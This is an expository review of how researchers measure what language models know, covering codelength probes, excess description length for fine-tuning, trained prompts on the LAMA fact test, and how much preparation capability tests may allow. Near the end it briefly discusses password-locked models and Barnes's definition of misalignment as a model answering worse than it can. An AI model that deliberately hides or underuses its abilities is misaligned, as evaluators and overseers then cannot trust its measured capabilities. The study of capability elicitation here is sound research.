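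Earlier researchers had widened such gaps by manually restricting the probe. Zhang and Bowman cut its training labels to 1%, and Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden units to 10. Voita and Titov argue that both were indirect ways of measuring the effort of learning, which codelength measures directly. Codelength is an improvement, but a short code shows only that the labels are easy to learn from the activations. A simple rule can be easy to learn from an untrained network too, so researchers still need an untrained network as a baseline.

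### Why more data can reverse the ranking

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, pointed out that codelength depends on how many labels the researcher has. Codelength is, on average, the area under the curve of a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples, up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two representations cross, the one with the shorter codelength on a small dataset can have the longer codelength on a larger one.

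Their example uses strings of random bits. The label is 1 if a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of ones. One representation is simply the label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw string. Say the strings have 100 bits and the errors affect 10% of labels. The noisy label is useful at once, but each true label goes on costing about 0.47 bits. With the raw string, a probe that solves linear equations pays one bit for each example that tells it something new about the hidden positions, and nothing for the rest. It can't pay more than 100 bits in total. After 100 labels the noisy label is ahead, at 47 bits against about 100. After 1,000 it is well behind, at 469 against 100. (An ordinary neural probe would struggle to find this rule at all.)

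Whitney and colleagues therefore count only the avoidable cost, over an unlimited supply of examples. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples, surplus description length is

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \left[ L(i) - H(Y \mid X) \right]$$

The entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that no predictor could remove. It is rarely known, so the researcher chooses a tolerable loss and counts only the loss above it, the surplus. With a tolerance of zero, the noisy label has an infinite surplus, because it never allows perfect prediction, and the raw string has a surplus of 100 bits. With a tolerance of half a bit per label, the noisy label has almost no surplus and the raw string has about 50 bits. The ranking still depends on the researcher's choice of what loss counts as solving the task, but no longer on how large the dataset happens to be.

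### From probes to fine-tuning

The same calculation works when the language model itself is being trained. When fine-tuning improves a model, its developer would like to know whether the training elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. This matters for safety because anyone with a little data may be able to unlock an ability the model already has.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this. Alice and Bob now begin with identical copies of a language model and agree on every detail of the training. Alice sends the training labels one by one, encoded using the model's current predictions, and Bob trains his copy as he receives them. He ends up with exactly the same fine-tuned model, without Alice having to send its weights, of which there may be billions.

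Some of the bits she sent improved the model, and others were just the cost of labels that remain hard to predict. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what it would cost to send the same number of new labels with the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

They call the result excess description length, or EDL. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on held-out examples. The sum covers only the first pass through the data, although training may continue for several more.

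Suppose the two learners in the first table keep training until both give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on new examples. Four new labels would then take 0.3 bits to encode, so the fast learner has learned about 1.3 bits and the slow one about 2.8.

Voita and Titov had already done a similar subtraction to estimate how many bits it takes to encode a probe, but they used the final probe's loss on its training data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) also compares the code length with the final model's fit to the training labels, and interprets the difference as the extra bits used to encode the model. The choice between training loss and held-out loss matters when a model memorises its data. If it memorises 1,000 coin flips, its training loss falls to zero, so all 1,000 bits count as learned. If the loss is measured on held-out flips instead, it stays at one bit per flip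 and no bits count as learned.

Surplus description length subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the kind could reach, while EDL subtracts the loss that the training run did reach. So for the same training run, EDL can't be larger than the surplus, and the two are equal if training finds the best model. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference per example goes to zero with unlimited data if training approaches the best loss. The difference in total bits need not go to zero, because small differences per example can add up over many examples.

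EDL should not be negative on average, since that would mean training made the model worse at predicting. Donoway and colleagues prove this under an assumption they call population monotonicity, which is that no update raises the expected loss on new data, on average. Before the model trains on example $i$, its expected loss on that example equals its expected loss on any new one. Under the assumption, each of these expected losses is at least as large as the expected loss after training, so the sum of the differences, which is the expected EDL, can't be negative.

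Real training can break the assumption, for example when the learning rate is too high or training continues after the model has begun to overfit. A model that has memorised coin flips may become overconfident on new ones. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a randomly chosen side, encoding each new flip takes 1.74 bits on average. If the overconfidence develops only in later passes, EDL for 1,000 flips would be about −740 bits.

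### Simple cases

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with simplified models of learning. When every example gets its own random label, EDL is about zero however long the training lasts, provided the model doesn't become overconfident. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word keeps its random label in new sentences, so a probe that learns these labels gains useful information, and its EDL should be positive.

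A single example can have a large effect even if it provides only one bit of information. Say a model can both add and multiply, but has no information about which of the two a new symbol stands for. One example in which 3 and 4 give 12 shows that the symbol means multiplication, and from then on the model answers nearly every question correctly.

Donoway and colleagues go further and say that one label can provide many more bits about the underlying rule than its own entropy. This is true only of surprising labels. If just one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" provides ten bits, because it eliminates the other 1,023 rules. But the label will probably be "no", and on average it provides about 0.01 bits. Mutual information is an average of this kind and can't exceed the label's entropy, so they are mistaken where they say that it can. *When Thoughts Become Memory*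 (2026), which compares examples in a prompt with fine-tuning on one codelength scale, correctly says that one context can save more bits than the entropy of the query, but not on average. In practice the "label" in fine-tuning is often a whole written answer, which can easily hold many bits.

Donoway and colleagues use another model for teaching, in which a learner has to see an example of every concept in a task before it can generalise. If there are 100 concepts and examples arrive at random, that takes about 519 examples on average. A simpler variant, with invented numbers, shows the effect on EDL. The task consists of 100 unrelated yes/no facts, and the learner guesses at facts it hasn't seen and remembers each one perfectly after a single example. The table compares this learner with the model that had to learn only what the symbol meant.

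| Training examples | Symbol: total EDL | Symbol: EDL per example | 100 facts: total EDL | 100 facts: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.020 | 9.2 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 26.8 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 59.8 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 |

For the symbol, EDL per example falls from the start. For the facts, it first rises, because early examples help with only a few of the test questions, then falls once most of the facts are familiar. Donoway and colleagues treat the first pattern as the signature of elicitation and the second as the signature of teaching. Total EDL alone can mislead, because a small total suggests elicitation only if the model has also improved a lot. After ten examples, the total is lower for the facts than for the symbol, at 0.5 bits, but only because the learner still knows fewer than ten of the facts.

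EDL is an average over the test data, so a rule for rare inputs adds little to it. A rule that saves one bit per question on 2% of the test questions lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits. EDL can therefore be low despite a big improvement on the few questions that a safety evaluator cares about.

Learning the format of the answers can also distort the curve. If the training answers all begin with "The answer is", the first few examples take extra bits to encode until the model has learned the phrase. EDL per example may then fall early, as in elicitation, even though the model hasn't learned the skill yet. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

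### What the experiments found

Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. They report that, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited an ability the model already had, but rose at first when training taught a new one. EDL dropped to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels.

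In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The prior training reduced the amount by a factor of 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape. The researchers knew which model had the skill because they had taught it, and the measure correctly distinguished that model from the one without the prior training.

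*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, extends the measurements to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more information.

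*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) limits how many parameters training can change instead of counting bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across tasks, model sizes and families, including reasoning models.

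Parameter counts do limit the number of bits. A hundred parameters stored with 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits. If Bob already has the original model and knows which parameters changed, Alice could send him the fine-tuned model in a 3,200-bit message. Any ability of the fine-tuned model that would take more than 3,200 bits to describe must have come mostly from the original weights.

Small add-on modules have a lower practical limit. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA, a method that trains a few small matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, starts to do worse than full fine-tuning beyond a certain number of bits per trained parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and above 1 for teaching. If it depended only on how much a parameter can store, it should be the same in both cases. They leave the theory behind the threshold as an open question.

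### Do few bits prove that the model already knew?

The one bit in the symbol example taught the model what the symbol means. It can hardly have taught the model to multiply, because learning that from nothing would take many more bits. So we should compare EDL with the number of bits a model without the skill would need to learn it.

Learning arbitrary facts takes a minimum number of bits. Nobody can teach 100 unrelated yes/no facts in ten bits, so a model that answers all of them after absorbing ten bits must have known most of them already. A skill that follows a short rule has no such minimum. Checking whether brackets balance takes a few lines of code, and a model good at picking up patterns might learn to do it from a handful of examples. The shortcut of counting brackets and checking the two ends may take even fewer bits to learn. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL measures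 improvement in prediction, whether it comes from understanding or from superficial patterns in the data.

A more capable model may also learn faster. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. The paper takes this as evidence that the largest model already had the ability. That is plausible, but a bigger model might also have learned more from the same solutions. The 29 solutions also amount to a large number of bits, since each is a long text.

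Fine-tuning on a larger dataset is more likely to add knowledge to a model. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models with correct labels and with labels produced without supervision. The two kinds of labels gave similar results at about 2,000 examples, but correct labels did better at about 30,000. The researchers' explanation is that larger runs probably teach the model something new.

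The count also depends on the training method. An aggressive learning rate can produce a better final model than a cautious one but a longer code, because its early predictions are worse. Two laboratories could therefore get different, equally valid EDLs from the same model and data. The estimate of how much information the finished model contains also depends on which code is used. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares the label-by-label method with a "requential" code, in which a series of teacher models stays close to the student and guides its training. The label-by-label estimate was typically several times larger.

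A severalfold uncertainty matters little when elicitation and teaching differ by a factor of a hundred, but it could change the conclusion in a borderline case. The safest use of EDL is to compare two models on the same task with the same training, when one of them is known to lack the ability. Donoway and colleagues could make such a comparison because they had themselves taught one model to multiply. A commercial model may have picked up a skill anywhere in its training data, and a similar model without that skill is much harder to find.

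## Do trained prompts retrieve facts or learn them?

A 2021 experiment showed that the facts used to train a prompt contain more information about the test answers than researchers had assumed. Until then, work on factual knowledge had relied on the argument that learning that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help anyone work out where John Donne was born, which made facts seem easier to test than skills.

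### Filling in the blank

The standard test of factual knowledge was LAMA (Language Model Analysis), from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). LAMA stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A person writes one template for each relation, such as "X was born in Y". Inserting the subject and hiding the object gives a cloze prompt, a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, and Petroni and colleagues count the fact as known if the model fills the gap correctly.

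Most later studies use the part of LAMA drawn from the database Wikidata. This part has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations. Every answer is a single token, because BERT, the main model in these studies, fills each gap with one token.

Petroni and colleagues argued that a model's score is a lower bound on what it knows. They had written only one template per relation, and they found that other wordings worked better for some relations. A model that fails on "Dante was born in ___" might succeed on another wording, as *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) also points out. Better prompts should therefore reveal more facts.

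The argument assumes that a right answer shows knowledge of the fact. Poerner and colleagues questioned this in 2019, pointing out that BERT may guess from an Italian-sounding name that someone was born in Rome. They made a version of LAMA without such helpful names, on which the hand-written templates later scored 21.8%, against 31.1% on the full set. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added a negation to each statement, or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". As its subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, suggests, these changes led models to give wrong answers.

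A model that guesses from a name is still using something it learned in its own training. Once researchers began to train the prompts too, some of the right answers could come from the prompt.

### Searching for better prompts

Researchers tried to raise the lower bound with three methods that fit prompts to facts of the same relation that were not in LAMA. LPAQA collects candidate templates by mining text and paraphrasing, then keeps those that do best on the training facts. AutoPrompt optimises a text prompt by searching for a few tokens to put between the subject and the gap. For citizenship, its prompt included the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

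The third method, OptiPrompt, comes from Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. It is a soft prompt of about five to ten vectors for each relation. Let $D_r$ be the training facts for relation $r$, about 800 of them, and $t_r(s)$ the prompt with subject $s$ inserted. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

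This is the average loss on the correct object $o$. These are the scores for the smaller of the two standard BERT models:

| Prompt | All facts | Capitals | Without helpful names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 68.0% | 21.8% |
| LPAQA | 34.1% | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 59.6% | 38.4% |

If these scores were lower bounds, BERT would know at least 48.6% of the facts, more than one and a half times as many as the hand-written templates had found. But every trained prompt did worse on capitals than the hand-written one, which is a reason for caution. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts work well for capitals and that the search missed them. However, capitals are also the relation where other facts help least, since nearly every country has a different capital.

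### What the training facts give away

Zhong and colleagues first checked whether they could predict LAMA's answers from the training facts alone, without a language model. Always guessing a relation's most common answer was right 17.3% of the time. In some relations, one answer dominates. In LAMA, the native language is French in 60% of cases, and 72% of the places in the continent relation are in Antarctica.

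They also trained a naive Bayes classifier. For a subject whose name consists of the tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, it picks the object $o$ with the highest value of

$$P(o \mid r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(o \mid w_i)$$

The first factor is how common the answer is for the relation, and the others are how often that answer occurs with each token in the name. The classifier was trained without BERT and got 24.6% of LAMA right. It scored 62.0% on manufacturers, 59.6% on memberships and 0.3% on capitals. The first two scores are high because a product's name can include its manufacturer, as in the BMW M Coupe, and organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA.

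Prompts might still be unable to exploit these patterns. To find out, Zhong and colleagues trained them on a copy of BERT with random weights, following the control functions of Pimentel and colleagues. Such a network knows no facts, so every right answer must come from the training facts. On a slightly smaller version of the test, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the real BERT and 19.9% with random weights. The breakdown by relation, on the full test, shows where the trained prompts gained:

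| Relation | Hand-written, BERT | OptiPrompt, BERT | OptiPrompt, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 62.1% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% |
| Musical genre | 0.8% | 63.6% | 55.3% |
| Record label | 9.6% | 45.5% | 37.5% |
| Manufacturer | 85.5% | 87.3% | 8.9% |

OptiPrompt gained most on continents, genres and record labels, where it also did well on a network with random weights, which stores no facts. Almost all its right answers on that network came from giving the most common answer every time. It gained nothing on capitals and birthplaces, where the training facts help little.

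This control can miss much of what can be learned from the training facts. For manufacturers, OptiPrompt scored only 8.9% with random weights, although naive Bayes scored 62.0% from the same facts. When Zhong and colleagues trained all the weights of the random BERT instead of just a prompt, it reached 70.2%.

AutoPrompt can learn from the training facts, even though it scored 0% on random weights. On the real BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. For the position a person held, it placed "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated" after the person's name, and BERT answered "bishop" in every case. The prompt scored 27.2%, against 8.0% for the hand-written template. "Bishop" is the right answer in almost exactly 27.2% of cases, so the score is no evidence that BERT knows what position anyone held.

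AutoPrompt's developers banned proper nouns and correct answers from the prompts to prevent this, but "consecrated" evidently suggests "bishop" strongly enough. It does so only in a model that has learned how the two words go together, which explains why the same method fails on a model with random weights. Even LPAQA's paraphrases can have this effect. Changing "has the position of ___" to "has the position of a ___" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

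A trained prompt's score is therefore not a lower bound on what the model knows, because it includes answers that the prompt itself supplied.

### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then tried to separate the two sources by dividing LAMA's 34,039 facts into easy and hard ones. They labelled a fact easy if any of three models could predict it from the training facts: naive Bayes, BERT retrained from random weights, and BERT retrained with only its word vectors randomised. They labelled the other 23,493 hard.

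| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written templates by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from the training facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on hard facts. Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from the training facts and at getting facts out of BERT.

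A right answer on a hard fact seems likely to come from recall, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't prove recall. A fact counts as hard if three particular models failed to predict it, and a different model might succeed. One hard fact is that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo. AutoPrompt answered Copenhagen and OptiPrompt answered Oslo. BERT may have remembered Hagerup. But OptiPrompt may instead have learned that the answer is usually a large city, while BERT recognised the surname as Norwegian. None of the three models could have combined these two clues, because none had BERT's knowledge of names.

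A correct answer on an easy fact doesn't have to come from the training facts either. The hand-written templates weren't trained on any facts, and they still got 41.5% of the easy facts right.

The hard facts can also make a trained prompt look worse than it should. They leave out most cases where the most common answer is correct, and trained prompts give that answer too often. For example, OptiPrompt put Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. On the 86 hard facts about memberships, the hand-written template scored 34.9% and OptiPrompt 14.0%, so training the prompt had hidden some facts that BERT could recall.

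### How much can a prompt teach?

Some researchers have hoped that prompts can learn little more than to give the same answer every time. Li and colleagues proposed prompts as probes for grammar for this reason. Their prompts did better than linear and MLP probes on all five tasks with GPT-2. When the model's weights were random, the prompts scored exactly the same as always choosing the most common label on three of the tasks (naming entity types, semantic roles and coreference). Li and colleagues concede that the prompts had at least learned which label was most common, as OptiPrompt had.

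*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, by Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), gives a theory of what prompts can do and tests it on coin flips. The researchers trained small networks to predict sequences of flips. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, the best possible prediction is

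$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

The trained networks come close to this rule. A prompt made of real flips acts as extra evidence about the coin. Suppose the test coin lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt with one head in six flips makes the first prediction 2/8, or 25%, which is too high. The network will also keep changing its estimate after every flip, although the coin's bias never changes. A prompt of several hundred flips, a fifth of them heads, would fix both problems.

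Genewein and colleagues tried every possible prompt of six coin flips, and none led the network to make the best possible predictions. A soft prompt of six vectors did, because it could put the network into states that no sequence of six flips produces.

The theory also predicts that prompting will sometimes fail. In one test, every sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, so an ideal predictor would consider only those two biases. But after any prompt of real flips, the network's belief about the bias has a single peak, so it can't favour both 0.2 and 0.8 over everything in between. Soft prompts might have escaped this limit, but neither six nor 25 vectors reached the optimum, while retraining the network's weights did. The theory also suggests that a prompt can't produce a substantially new kind of behaviour if no task in the original training required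 it.

This limit protects a test of facts less than it seems to, because a prompt that can't teach a new skill may still supply a good deal of information about the test. The network could already predict coin flips, but it had no information about this coin's 20% chance of heads until the soft prompt supplied it. Similarly, BERT already had the word "bishop", and AutoPrompt's prompt supplied the information that it was a good answer.

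Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts on networks with random weights. In an untrained transformer, a six-vector prompt was enough to predict both the two-coin sequences and coins of unknown bias quite well, though not optimally. The network had to use earlier flips to predict later ones, so the prompt did more than make it repeat one answer. Performance fell quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in training. On an untrained LSTM, soft prompts had very little effect. A plausible reason is that attention averages over earlier tokens even with random weights, which gives the transformer something close to a count of heads that the prompt can use.

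This result adds to the doubts about using random weights to show that a prompt learns poorly. Li and colleagues' prompts learned little with a GPT-2 that had random weights, but their tasks were much harder than coin flips, and they used 116,000 training examples, while Genewein and colleagues used 256,000 sequences.

### Counting the vectors in a prompt

If a prompt can carry information into a model, its length might indicate how much the model needed. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses this idea to measure how far a model is from a behaviour. For a model $M$, a set of training data $D$ and a loss $T$ that counts as success, the conditional distance is the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that is enough:

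$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{n : L(M,D,n) \leq T\}$$

Here $L(M,D,n)$ is the model's loss with a trained prompt of $n$ vectors. When there is no obvious loss threshold, Nordby looks for the prompt length beyond which adding vectors no longer lowers the loss. The table gives losses for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

| Task | No prompt | 1 vector | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
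| Repeat a string of one token | 19.1 | 1.81 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Repeat a string of nine tokens | 13.3 | 6.42 | 1.16 | 0.005 |
| Find a path on a small grid | 4.00 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.31 | 1.11 |

Nordby interprets a short distance as a sign that the behaviour is natural to the model. Repetition fits this interpretation well, since language models commonly have circuits for repeating patterns. As a check, Nordby trained prompts for ordinary text prediction on the Pythia models' own training data. These prompts did not lower the loss, so soft prompts don't improve a model at everything.

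On chess, the loss kept falling up to about 512 vectors, where it was 0.99. Even then the model had trouble producing legal moves. Nordby suspects that the model had no real chess ability, and that the vectors were using scattered parts of it to improve surface features such as the format of the moves. If so, the trained prompt was mostly supplying new information rather than retrieving what the model already knew.

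The trained prompt certainly had the capacity to learn facts. In the chess experiment, a separate small network computes each of the prompt's vectors from the players' ratings. For 1,024 vectors, these networks have about 68 million trainable parameters in total, nearly as many as Pythia-70M. For any given pair of ratings, the prompt still consists of about 524,000 numbers. Nordby trained the networks on 28 million tokens.

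A long prompt thus suggests that training taught the model something, but a short prompt could do so too. One vector in Pythia-70M contains 512 numbers, which could easily be enough to specify one common answer or a simple shortcut. Nordby found that larger models needed fewer vectors for some tasks, but their vectors are also wider, so part of that advantage may come from each vector holding more information. Excess description length has a similar weakness. Nordby adds that most training runs stopped before the loss had levelled off, so some distances may be too long.

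### Many prompts for each fact

Newer tests of factual knowledge often vary the wording instead of searching for one best prompt. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) expanded LAMA to 100 templates per relation. People wrote five, GPT-4 paraphrased each 19 times, and reviewers removed poor paraphrases. Combined with alternative names for the subjects, the templates give about 6.5 million prompts, or about 260 per question. Recent models predict the next word and can't fill a gap in the middle of a sentence directly, so the prompts include an instruction to name the missing word.

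These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with no examples in the prompt and with four solved examples that use the same template as the question:

| Facts counted as known | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all templates | 34.3% | 72.7% |
| Best template for each relation | 71.0% | 77.3% |
| At least one prompt succeeds | 87.6% | 86.3% |

When the prompt includes no examples, the choice of template matters a lot, which supports Petroni and colleagues' point that a single template misses many facts. Zhao and colleagues offer the last row as an approximate upper limit on the model's knowledge. It shouldn't be read as a lower limit, because there are few continents, and a model that gave varied answers to 260 prompts would probably name the right one at least once.

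Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect of examples to a gap between what models have memorised and what they can recall. The format of the answer also contributes. Four examples from unrelated relations raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 52.1%, while the share of one-word answers rose from 16% to 81%. Such examples contain almost no information about the facts being tested, so this gain is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

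Examples of the same relation, in varied templates, raised accuracy further, to 68.7%. They make the expected kind of answer clearer, but they can also reveal common answers. For instance, Antarctica would be the answer to about three of four random facts from LAMA's continent relation. Zhao and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much each effect contributes to the extra gain.

Gekhman and colleagues' 2025 experiment, described at the start, moved further from the cloze test by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers.

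### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

Zhao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 66.2% to 59.0%. They suggest that the model lost some of its knowledge. It might instead have kept the facts but become worse at retrieving them through these prompts. It is hard to distinguish these explanations by testing ordinary models, because nobody controls how the model learned each fact.

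Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, controlled this by inventing countries and capitals. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M in two stages. In the first stage, they gave one copy 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and gave the other the same facts in five forms, including questions and "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, they trained both copies on identical statements of 1,000 new facts. They then tested both on the new capitals using several forms of prompt, most of which neither copy had been trained on.

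| Form of the request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies had learned the new facts, as the first row shows, but one could produce hardly any of them after a colon. Training it four times longer on the statements didn't help. A researcher who tested it only with the list form in the second row would have concluded that it knew none of them. Even the five-form copy did poorly on a form that shared no two-token sequence with the forms from its first stage.

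The first stage helped even when its facts were false. When Jang and colleagues gave every country another country's capital in that stage, the model retrieved 68.1% of the new capitals, averaged over the two forms in the middle rows. When the first stage used currencies instead of capitals, the model retrieved 94.4%. After training on statements alone, it retrieved 1.2%. A model can therefore learn how to answer a kind of request separately from learning the answers.

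They also made the failing copy retrieve facts it had already learned, without more training. They computed the difference between the activations just before the answer for two prompts that mention no capital, "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding this difference to the activations for "- Capital of X:" raised accuracy from 0.0% to 92.1%. A single fixed vector computed without any capitals can't supply a thousand different capitals, so the answers must have come from the model.

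The experiments used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and taught them facts under controlled conditions, and Jang and colleagues caution that learning from natural text may work differently. Retrieval was already less fragile in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which got 60.3% on the list form without help. Still, the results suggest a way to fix the tests that Zhong and colleagues criticised. Researchers could train a birthplace prompt on currencies, or on deliberately wrong birthplaces, and check which cities it favours when the subject's name is missing. Such a prompt could learn how to ask for an answer but would have much less chance to learn which answers are usually right.

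## How much preparation may a capability test give the model?

Keeping a skill out of the training examples is harder than keeping out a fact. A prompt trained on currencies can't contain the capital of Peru, but a prompt with a few worked sums may show the model how to add. With no preparation, though, a model may fail only because the prompt doesn't make clear what the tester wants, so the tester has to decide how much help to allow.

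### When does a model count as capable?

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, took up this question in a 2021 post that called for research on measuring alignment. She used a definition that she and her colleagues had written for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. A model counts as capable of a task X if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Someone can get it to do X by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, by editing its internals, or by some other technique that brings out a latent ability and doesn't add a new one.
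2. The model can do another task, Y, and it needs to do X in order to do Y.

Barnes needed such a definition because she counts a bad answer as misalignment only if the model could have given a better one and could tell that the user wanted it.

The first condition allows a great deal of preparation. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 200 million tokens of mathematics problems would be only one five-thousandth of the original training, but they could still teach it plenty of mathematics. The clause about latent abilities is meant to exclude such cases, but we can apply it only if we can already tell eliciting an ability from teaching it, which is what the test was supposed to do. Barnes wrote in the discussion under the post that the fine-tuning should be minimal enough to reveal knowledge without adding it, and that she had no precise criterion for this. Excess description length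 is a later attempt at such a criterion.

She has a more usable rule for prompts. A change of prompt is acceptable if it adds no information about the task, meaning it wouldn't help a person do better. Presenting a question as a text to complete passes this test. AutoPrompt's "consecrated" would fail, because a person who read it would also guess "bishop" more often. The rule can't be applied to soft prompts, since nobody can read them.

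Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and it possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. This definition is narrower than Barnes's because it excludes capabilities that only fine-tuning brings out. Under either definition it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has found.

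### Testing one skill through another

The second condition lets a tester look for X without asking for it. In the discussion of Barnes's post, X is adding one-digit numbers and Y is adding three-digit numbers. Adding 347 and 285 in columns means first adding 7 and 5, then 4, 8 and the carried 1. If a model reliably gets such sums right but gets 7 + 5 wrong when asked, an inability to add digits probably isn't the cause. Barnes would call it misalignment if fine-tuning improved a model's three-digit sums but not its one-digit ones, though she expects some of this to happen anyway because the model has overfitted to long sums.

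A commenter objected that an outside observer can never know that Y requires X. At most, the observer knows that Y requires some computation whose result implies the answer to X. For example, some models read a three-digit number as a single token, and such a model might have learned that 107 + 105 is 212 without adding 7 and 5 as a separate step. A person can deduce 7 + 5 from that answer by subtracting 200, but the model may be unable to.

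Barnes agreed that the condition needs some assumption about the model's internals. She replied that a model which has X only as part of something larger is close enough to having X, because it might separate X out after a little thought or training. She was concerned with safety, particularly whether a model could use its knowledge of X to outsmart people who lack it.

The commenter also thought the second condition was unnecessary, because prompting or light fine-tuning should bring out any X that the model can separate from the rest. Barnes thought there could be exceptions, because the part of a model that works out X might feed into its plans but not its answers, much as people use knowledge they can't put into words. Jang and colleagues' model is a mild case of knowledge not reaching the output, since it had learned a thousand capitals but could produce hardly any of them after a colon.

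Her reply is good enough for a safety evaluator, who loses little by slightly overestimating a model. But for someone studying what the model knows, success at Y supports only the weaker claim that X follows from something the model can do. A better choice of Y can support a stronger claim. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a large model could memorise many of the sums. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that adds those reliably must use a procedure that works on smaller parts, though these might be groups of digits rather than single digits.

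### What a few examples convey

The most common preparation is a few-shot prompt, which includes solved examples to show the model the format of the answer. Zhao and colleagues used one for this purpose with Llama 3.

Examples also show which task the tester has in mind. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) points out that without examples the task may be unclear, because a model trained to predict text could validly continue the prompt in several ways.

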